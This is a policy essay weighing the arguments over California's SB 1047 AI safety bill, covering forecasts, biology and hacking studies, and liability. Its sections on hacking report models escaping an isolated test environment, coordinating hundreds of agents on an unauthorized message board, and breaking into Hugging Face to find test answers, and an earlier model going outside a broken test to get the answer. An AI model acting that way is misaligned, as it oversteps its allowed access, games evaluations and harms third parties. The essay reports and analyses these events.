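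LeCun argued that if dangerous AI systems will be of a kind that does not yet exist, rules written now will fit the wrong systems. In an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, he compared regulating leading AI models to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before the jet was invented. He called rules on research and development counterproductive and wanted governments to regulate products instead. Ng made the same complaint about SB 1047 in TIME, where, according to VentureBeat, he accused its drafters of regulating "a general purpose technology rather than applications of that technology".

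The aviation comparison can support either side. After Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, the federal government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. The 1926 rules covered propeller planes that were already carrying people, as LeCun would recommend. But when the first passenger jets entered service in 1952, the country already had inspectors and about 25 years of practice investigating crashes, and Wiener wanted something similar for AI. At a committee hearing on 18 June 2024, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked him what harm waiting would do. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media, and had acted only after the damage.

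A larger gap in LeCun's case is that none of the bill's critical harms requires human-level intelligence. A model would not need to plan or understand the world as a person does to help someone make a nerve agent or to write the code for an attack on a power grid. The bill could therefore have been justified even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models.

To close the gap, LeCun also needs the claim he made to Fridman that a language model gives a would-be weapon maker little beyond what a search engine and a library already offer. This claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do, bears far more on SB 1047 than anything about children and optic nerves. It was also closer to the sponsors' position than the tone of the posts suggests. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action at the June hearing, told the committee that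 current models did not pose the risks in the bill "but the next generation may". LeCun agreed with him about current models but not about the next generation.

LeCun has not changed his mind about the technology. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published in the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He had left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a start-up that works on the alternative, so he now has a financial as well as a scientific stake in this premise. His continued belief in it is weak evidence about whether SB 1047 was a good idea, for the reason just given.

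### Meta's letter

For months Meta left the public argument mostly to trade associations. On 25 June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent a letter to Newsom's staff and key legislators. The POLITICO newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) described the letter as the first time the company had spoken out on state AI regulation. Sherman wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent.

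Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Sherman's five-page letter. Sherman began by agreeing with Wiener's aim of "safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models". He then said the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and that it asked more of companies releasing open models than they could realistically do. He also thought it would close off a main way for small businesses and start-ups to compete. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) quotes further complaints that the bill would make AI "less safe" and "introduce regulatory fragmentation", meaning a different set of rules in each state.

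Wiener replied the same day. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," he said. Both statements were true, but they didn't quite answer Sherman's point, which, like Li's and LeCun's, was about indirect harm to small firms. A witness at the June hearing made this point more candidly than any of them. He spoke for a San Diego company that forecasts the weather in thousands of microclimates for farmers and wineries, and he conceded that, "in all honesty", the bill would not cover its model. He worried that a big model underneath a small company's product could be shut down because other people had misused it. The shutdown clause did not threaten a small company that ran its own downloaded copy, but one that used a model through its developer's servers was exposed to a shutdown, as it already was to the developer's other decisions.

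Sherman's letter did not rely on LeCun's view of language models. Meta would have had difficulty using that view, because it was promoting its own language models, Llama, as the foundation on which other companies should build. An argument that frontier models pose no serious danger would also have been hard to reconcile with the safety promises Meta had made in Seoul a month earlier. The two cases would therefore fail for different reasons. A federal agency could have removed Meta's main complaint by publishing an agreed set of tests, but this would not have affected LeCun's argument, which depended on language models not leading directly to human-level AI.

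Meta had a great deal at stake. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported in August that people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times. If a later Llama model had been large enough for the bill to cover, Meta would have kept a duty of care toward copies it could neither see nor recall. Lovely points out that Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm led much of the campaign against the bill, also sat on Meta's board. These facts explain why Meta wrote the letter, but they are not evidence about whether the standards existed, because a company with much to lose will look hard for flaws in a bill and some of those it finds will be real.

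Meta did less than Anthropic to get the flaws fixed. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that in early August Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told members of the newspaper's editorial board that Meta was "aligned" with Wiener's description of the bill and his goals but remained worried about innovation. He also said that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta declined to discuss the amendments of 15 August. Anthropic had proposed detailed edits and got much of what it asked for, so it was evidently possible to edit the bill. McKinley may have meant that no edit would satisfy Meta while developers could still be held responsible for what other people did with a released model, as they could under the August text.

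After the veto, Meta spokesperson Jamie Radice told The Verge that the company was pleased. She wrote that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation, hurt business growth and job creation" and broken with California's tradition of fostering open-source development.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research bodies launched by IBM and Meta, opposed the bill before Meta did. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, published in May, the group argued that outsiders can examine a model and find its weaknesses when its weights are public. This was a reason for Sherman's later claim that the bill would reduce safety. The group preferred rules on risky applications. Failing that, it asked for three changes to the bill.

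The AI Alliance wanted a workable version of the exemption for models that their developers could show to be harmless, duties limited to what a developer controls, and explicit exceptions for open source. In June the Legislature instead dropped the exemption. It limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control but kept the duty of care for copies held by others. It never granted the open-source exceptions. When the Alliance asked Newsom for a veto, it wrote that its concerns of May "remain", though only about half of them still applied.

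### "No existing benchmarks"

Sherman's best argument was that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. Because of this gap, a coalition of trade groups had already asked legislators to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, finish its work first and to leave safety protocols tied to its standards for later. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, published the coalition's letter to the Senate.

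Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, made the same complaint in a letter to Wiener on 7 August. She called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and said the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations were significantly underdeveloped (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In a later letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, members of the committee called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

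Sherman wrote as a developer who would have had to meet the bill's duties. Lofgren doubted that the duties would protect anybody, because they rested on immature science. She supported regulating what she called demonstrable risks, and she liked the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster. Lovely notes that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. As with Meta, these interests are relevant but don't refute her argument.

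Lofgren was wrong or out of date on one point, her claim that the bill required firms to "adhere to" guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. An early version had a similar requirement, but Wiener agreed to remove "covered guidance" at the hearing on 18 June, and the bill as passed required developers only to consider such guidance. Sherman's "mandate to meet standards that don't exist" needs the same correction, since SB 1047 let each company choose its own tests.

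The supporters' main reply, which Bengio also gave, was that the companies had already promised to do this work. Kagan told the committee so a week before Sherman sent his letter, and named Meta among the companies that had made the promise in Seoul. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the assessments "broadly align with national and international guidelines". Wiener had brought Chris Painter to answer technical questions. Painter was the policy director of METR, an organisation that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models for dangerous abilities.

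But Sherman had not quite denied that. A benchmark, in his sense, is an agreed test whose results have known meanings. If a laboratory asks a model a hundred questions about growing a pathogen and the model gets 60 right, the laboratory has run a test, but nobody can yet say whether 60 is alarming or how much those answers would help a real attacker. A company can honestly both promise to run such tests and say that no standard exists for judging them.

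The reply therefore works well against the claim that the bill demanded the impossible, but less well against the claim that it left companies unsure of their legal position. Some opponents did make the first claim, saying that a developer would have to prove its model safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* accepts that literal proof would be impossible, or nearly so. None of the bill's standards, from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, required such proof.

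The uncertainty was real, because a company that had tested its model as well as it knew how would have learned only in court whether that was enough. Anthropic shared Meta's worry but proposed that companies write their own safety plans and be held liable after a catastrophe if a plan had fallen short of "best practices or relevant standards" and had materially contributed to the harm. This would have removed the risk of a lawsuit over an untested theory of safety before anything had gone wrong, but a judge would still have needed a standard to decide whether a plan fell short. Courts face this problem in negligence cases in every new industry, and they usually look at what careful competitors were doing at the time, so Meta's position would have depended on how its testing compared with that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

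Waiting for NIST was politically risky because the agency's work on AI standards came largely from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal. Lovely pointed out in August that the trade associations did not mention this when they asked California to wait. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so a legislature that had followed the advice would have been waiting for standards from a process that had just lost its mandate.

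### Who was the alarmist?

The opponents' other main charge was that the bill came from people with an exaggerated fear of AI. LeCun described its author as an "apocalyptic cult guru", according to Benzinga. The author was Wiener, whom a Politico profile quoted by Lovely called a business-friendly moderate by San Francisco's standards, so LeCun probably had in mind somebody else who had worked on the bill. Lofgren, more politely, found the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

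The bill's origins gave the charge some basis. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Bengio signed. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the center took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to the risk of extinction. The Assembly committee's staff opened their analysis with a passage from an open letter about human extinction and called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that risk.

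The bill's duties addressed harms smaller than existential risk. The Nation (2024) replied to Lofgren that existential risk was not the bill's direct concern, and that rejecting the bill for leaving out other harms was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it ignores floods. Wiener made the same point to Goldman, noting that other California bills that year dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. This is a sound reply to Lofgren's complaint about priorities, but it does not answer LeCun, who denied that the harms the bill targeted were likely.

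Lovely argued that the bill's opponents could not consistently claim both that AI would matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it could never enable a catastrophe. This argument works against an investor who promotes the next generation of models as revolutionary, but not against LeCun, who expects the revolution to come later and from a different kind of machine.

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the incubator Y Combinator saying that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", and that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The claim about jail came from a clause, dropped in August, that made companies certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which means a deliberate lie. The doctor who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten noted that he signs medical leave forms under the same penalty and does not go to prison when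 a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists perjury among the provisions that opponents misdescribed, along with the safety standard, the shutdown duty and the range of companies covered.

LeCun's question about the end of California's technology industry belongs with these. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that people in technology had predicted a general exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that nobody had left. The precedent is fair up to a point, but the part of SB 1047 that LeCun and Meta both feared made companies answer for what other people did with their products, and the privacy law had no such requirement.

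## Was catastrophic harm close enough to justify a law?

SB 1047 would have regulated models that nobody had released yet, to prevent harms that no model had caused. Whether that was sensible depended partly on timing. California needed a law soon if models were two or three years from being able to help with a mass-casualty attack, but legislators could wait for better science if models were twenty years away. Both sides made forecasts in the late summer of 2024, and enough has happened since to grade them, although nobody worded them with grading in mind.

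### The forecasts

In their letter of 7 August 2024, Bengio and colleagues wrote that throwing out the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and that this would "become even more evident within a year", when companies released the next generation of systems. They also saw "a real possibility" that, without appropriate precautions, some catastrophic risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades".

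The first prediction is bolder because it has a date. The professors hedged the second heavily. It covers only some of the risks and applies only if appropriate precautions are not taken. It also predicts only that a risk will emerge, and a risk can exist for years without hurting anyone. A decade without catastrophe would therefore not refute them unless models had also stopped getting closer to the abilities they feared. The fair test is whether those abilities have grown.

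Other supporters made similar forecasts. The laboratory employees who wrote to Newsom in September believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* acknowledged disagreement about how fast AI would develop, but said increasingly dangerous systems were possible "in the next few years".

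LeCun made his own forecast in the September post that VentureBeat quoted, accusing the bill's supporters of "wild overestimates of their employer's lead and their ability to make fast progress". He gave no date and named no ability that models would still lack by then, so the only claim anyone can check is that progress would be slower than the employees expected.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, also doubted the danger. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he said the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated" because people confused a model's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He thought it overkill to apply the bill's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry. But the bill targeted general models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a general model that can write poetry can also write code to exploit a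 security flaw.

The eight members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto the bill called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported two years later. That was an accurate description of 2024, and one of the bill's own sponsors had said much the same about the models then on sale.

### What experiments had shown by 2024

Researchers had run a few experiments on whether language models help people make biological weapons. Most of the published ones tested planning and information-gathering on paper, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

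Soice and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a class exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine, so it could not show what the chatbots had added.

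Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who had access to a language model with people who did not. At the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest gave small teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

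These results fitted LeCun's claim about marginal risk. They were small studies, though, and they tested models well below the bill's threshold.

The evidence on hacking pointed to faster change. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested AI agents on fifteen real security flaws that were already public. An agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without. The other models they tried exploited none. GPT-4 could use a flaw somebody else had found but could rarely find one itself. In *Cybench* (2024), Zhang and colleagues gave agents forty tasks from professional hacking competitions. Without hints, the agents solved only tasks that the fastest human teams had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken a human team almost 25 hours.

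On 12 September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, OpenAI released o1-preview. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, rated the model a "medium" risk for weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The card also describes a hacking test in which the target failed to start. The model found a misconfigured management interface, used it to restart the target and read out the answer. OpenAI correctly judged this harmless, but the model had gone outside a broken test to get the answer.

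A legislator who read this evidence in 2024 would have seen that there was no measured increase in the danger from biology, and that AI hacking ability was rising steeply but had not yet reached a dangerous level. Bengio's side based its case on that rise, while LeCun's side pointed to what AI could do at the time.

### The first year

OpenAI released its next-generation model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, exactly a year after the professors' letter. By then, two leading developers had changed what they were willing to say about biological weapons.

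In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for models able to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out. OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It stated in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

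The first draft of SB 1047 had asked developers whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Two of the companies most likely to be covered, one of which had opposed the bill, were now saying they couldn't do so for biology. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener quoted the group's finding that the companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

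This makes the first prediction about half right. A company reaches a precautionary threshold when it cannot rule out that its model is dangerous, which is weaker than finding that it is, and a company that calls its model powerful is also advertising it. The two companies' precautions support the professors on the speed of progress. But the companies took them without a law requiring it, which weakens the professors' claim that rejecting the bill was a mistake, at least for developers who keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive.

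### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's models of the same period a much harder test between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

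The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together approximate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives and safety training but no protocols, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

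The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. The researchers did not find an effect of that size, which would have been hard to miss.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. If language models doubled the odds of success, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, by the researchers' own calculation. Their confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

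The partial results lean toward a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models did worst on assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

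The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, which supports LeCun's scepticism on this point. It also comes close to a question a court would have faced under SB 1047, because the internet-only group resembled the "ordinary person" in the bill's exclusion for public information. That group achieved nearly everything the novices with AI did, at a similar rate.

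But the bill was also meant to address the risk from people who already know some biology, and in OpenAI's 2024 experiment experts had seemed to gain more from a model than students did. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their trial was easier than a real attack in that the laboratory and supplies were already in place and the tasks were separate exercises, but harder in that participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. This gives little reason to doubt the numbers, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

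### Hacking, from 2024 to 2026

No equivalent trial exists for hacking, but the change since 2024 is larger. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Two years earlier, GPT-4 exploited one flaw in fifteen when it was not given a description of the flaw. OpenAI made the designation itself, but it also restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers as a result, which a company would not do merely to advertise.

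OpenAI's models had already broken into another company by then. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems, with their usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), which called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", the models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that investigators counted about 1,200 agents, or separately running AI workers, on a message board the agents had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

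Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with publicly available models. Its staff wrote that autonomous AI attack tools were "no longer theoretical", in contrast to the word "hypothetical" in the congressional letter of 2024. Although the reported data access was limited, the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

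LeCun's forecast did badly on hacking. He may still be right that none of these models understands the world as he thinks an intelligent machine must. But the employees he called naive had warned about cyberattacks, and within two years models from three companies were carrying out attacks that nobody had asked for. His gibe about their employers' lead has held up better, since three companies with the same problem in the same summer can't have been far apart. The employees' warning has not fully come true either, because they wrote about critical infrastructure, and a site for sharing AI models probably doesn't count as that.

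### Would the break-in have counted under the bill?

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the break-in would have counted as a safety incident only if it matched one of the four events listed in the bill and "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). OpenAI's account omits the training compute and cost of the two models involved, but a leading company's best models of 2026 would very probably have exceeded the bill's thresholds for both.

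The first listed event is a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI's staff had asked for hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the agents were doing as they were told. But as KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, pointed out, the models were told to hack, not to leave the building. OpenAI also wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", which would have made it hard for its lawyers to argue otherwise. The third event, a critical failure of technical controls, fits even better, because the isolated environment was the control and it failed.

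Proving the higher risk would have been harder. OpenAI could have said that its agents wanted test answers, that Hugging Face stopped them, and that nothing they did made mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage any more likely. The Attorney General could have replied that for several days hundreds of agents acted outside their developer's control, using stolen credentials, inside a company whose files other people build into their own software. The Attorney General seems to have the stronger argument, since the condition concerns risk and the agents could have done far worse with the same access. A court might still have disagreed that the risk was "demonstrably" higher.

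If the break-in did count, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have applied even though the incident began in a test, because the reporting duty had no exception for evaluations. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and, according to KQED, days after Hugging Face had shut it down. A legal deadline might therefore have made OpenAI report the incident only a few days sooner.

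Incident reporting could have helped more if it had covered the events before the hack. Axios reported OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* refers to a breakout by OpenAI's agents that went on for months before the hack. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the breakout as an incident, the Attorney General might have received a report before the agents reached Hugging Face.

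The break-in was not a critical harm under SB 1047. The conduct fits the bill's category for models that act with limited human oversight, since breaking into a company's servers is a crime in California. But the category also requires mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Nobody died, and Hugging Face put no figure on its losses. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost to OpenAI, not Hugging Face, in the millions.

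The law California did pass, SB 53, was narrower on this point. Mission Local reported that state officials said the break-in did not meet its reporting threshold. While drafting SB 53, legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. SB 1047 would have included increases in risk, so it had a better chance of covering an event like this one.

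The people with the most reason to point to a critical harm, if one had happened anywhere, have pointed to the break-in. In September 2026 Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact and described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as "a warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). If a model had visibly caused mass casualties, they would surely have mentioned that first. The omission is weaker evidence about harms that a model only helped with, because an attacker who got useful advice from a chatbot has no reason to say so.

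### Acting before harm

Neither growing AI capability nor the absence of a catastrophe settles whether California should have acted in 2024, when legislators had to decide based on what they knew. The case for acting then depends on what an early law would have gained over a later one, and that depends on how quickly a state can respond once the danger is plain.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its audits and main penalties would have begun in January 2026, 23 months later. If California had passed nothing and waited for the Hugging Face break-in, a similar bill introduced in February 2027 would, on the same timetable, have brought audits in January 2029, two and a half years after the warning. OpenAI's models went from the modest hacking scores of 2024 to a "Critical" designation in less time than that. The real delay would have been shorter, because a legislature can move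 faster after a scare and California passed SB 53 in the meantime. An early law is still worth having if it prevents harm during that delay. Someone who expected danger within years had good reason to want one, while someone who expected it in decades had almost none. Bengio and LeCun's disagreement over timing therefore mattered far more to the bill than their disagreement over whether machines can think.

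Another problem with waiting for evidence is that careful experiments on people take months, so a legislature that insists on them will always be looking at the previous generation of models. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work for the novice trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. Bengio made a related point in Fortune when he wrote that society could not wait for the open release of much more capable models before acting.

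The opponents' best reply is that an early law can target the wrong risks. Members of the House Science Committee had cited disagreement within the field of AI safety, and LeCun made the same complaint with his remark about regulating jets in 1925. The bill did target one risk well. Its 2024 definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without anyone's request, and this happened two years later. The weapons provisions look less well targeted so far, at least for novices.

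Precaution also has drawbacks that its supporters seldom considered. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead. They said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Still, rules that push developers toward stricter filters will sometimes block the people under attack.

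Testing also carries risks. The employees who supported the bill had called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models can cause severe harm, and SB 1047 would have required such tests before release. The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of that kind. The bill left each company to decide how securely to contain its tests.

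## What the bill would have changed about developers' liability

People harmed in an attack carried out with an AI model could have sued the model's developer in California with or without SB 1047. Supporters cited this in telling start-ups that the bill added little risk, while opponents said it added a great deal. The bill would have kept the ordinary standard of care, as supporters claimed. But it would also have established that developers had a duty to guard against such attacks, a question the courts had left open, and it would have let the state enforce that duty.

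### Negligence law without the bill

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and caused them harm as a result. This is easy to prove if a mechanic forgets to tighten a wheel and it comes off on the freeway.

Duty, breach and causation are harder to prove against the developer of a model that a criminal has used. Californians owe each other a general duty of ordinary care, but courts can make exceptions, and they hesitate to hold one person responsible for someone else's crime. No California appellate court seems to have decided by 2024 whether an AI developer owes a duty to the victims of such a crime. To prove breach, the victims would need to know how the company had tested its model, and no general law required it to run tests or keep records of them. The company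 could also argue that it did not cause the harm because the attacker would have succeeded without its help.

Liability also depends on the kind of damage. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most use of software. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision under which a contract can bar a negligence claim for purely financial loss. That argument is fair for a customer who loses money on a bad product, but it does not apply to a stranger whom an attacker injures, because the stranger never signed a contract. Businesses that lose only trade have a weaker claim than injured strangers. In 2019 the same court refused to let shops near the Aliso Canyon gas leak recover lost income, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone in the shops.

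### What the bill added

The final text would have allowed the Attorney General to sue over any violation. A developer that broke its safety duties would have faced a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties would have applied from 1 January 2026. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. For the smallest covered model, the caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Cloud operators and auditors would have faced much smaller fixed penalties, starting at $50,000.

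The state could have sought a penalty if a developer's violation had led to a single death, because the condition for a penalty did not mention critical harm, even though the developer's duties concerned mass casualties and damage on a similar scale. On 1 July Wiener (2024) had assured Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator that the Attorney General could sue a developer only if it neglected its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs". His description was narrower than both the bill's text at the time and its final version.

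The bill would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and the final text did not make this conditional on harm. A court could have ordered a company to repair an inadequate safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. In the spring version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, injunctions were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while the penalty clause had no such limit. Anthropic (2024) objected in its letter of 23 July that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". The August amendments met that objection but left the Attorney General free to seek injunctions before any harm. Carissa Véliz's summary therefore went too far in crediting the amendments with ending lawsuits before a catastrophe. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the Attorney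 General's remaining power was much narrower than before but "still a vector for overreach".

The bill would not have let private citizens sue under it, except that employees could have asked a court for a temporary order if their company silenced or punished them for reporting a danger. Victims would have kept their existing claims, some of which would have become easier to win. California's rules of evidence allow a court to presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so a victim might have used a violation of SB 1047 in an ordinary lawsuit. The published protocols and audit reports would also have helped victims.

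The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto users. It would have required courts to disregard a corporate structure that a company had unreasonably set up to avoid liability.

| | Ordinary negligence law | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The Attorney General |
| Action before any harm | Rare | Injunctions |
| Standard | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, with four factors for the court to weigh |
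| Duty to protect people from a user's crimes | Unsettled for AI developers | Written into the law for critical harms |
| Protocol, test records, audits | Not required | Required |
| Money | Damages, including punitive damages in extreme cases | The same, plus penalties tied to the cost of computing |

Anthropic wrote that the bill clarified tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks". This was more accurate than Wiener's description of the bill's liability as "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". Wiener was right that existing law covers models of every size and lets any injured person sue. But a duty written into statute helps a victim more than one that a court might recognise, so the bill would have made a real change for the few companies it covered.

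### Misuse that nobody could foresee

Opponents' most common complaint about liability was that developers would be held responsible for crimes they could not have predicted. In a May letter published by SIIA, an industry coalition argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, not with a developer "who could not foresee" it. Meta made a similar complaint in its letter, and Li wrote that no developer could predict every possible use of a model.

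In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Andrew Ng objected to holding AI developers liable for harmful uses of their models. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, Ng argued, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and people would lose blenders as well as bombs. He added that nobody knows how to make a model that others cannot turn to harmful uses. Further training can remove the safeguards from an open model, and carefully worded prompts can get past those of a closed one. LeCun had recommended Ng's case against the bill in July.

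Anthropic answered this argument in its July letter, though it did not mention Ng. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that a model is different because its developer can train it to refuse. Ng's evidence shows that refusals often fail, so no developer could promise to prevent all misuse. Developers may still be able to make misuse harder, and a duty of reasonable care requires only that.

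The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which Bengio signed, listed four conditions that all had to hold before a developer could owe damages. A critical harm had to occur, and the model had to be a covered model. The model also had to have contributed something the attacker could not have got from a search engine, a weak AI model or other public sources, and the developer had to have failed to take reasonable care.

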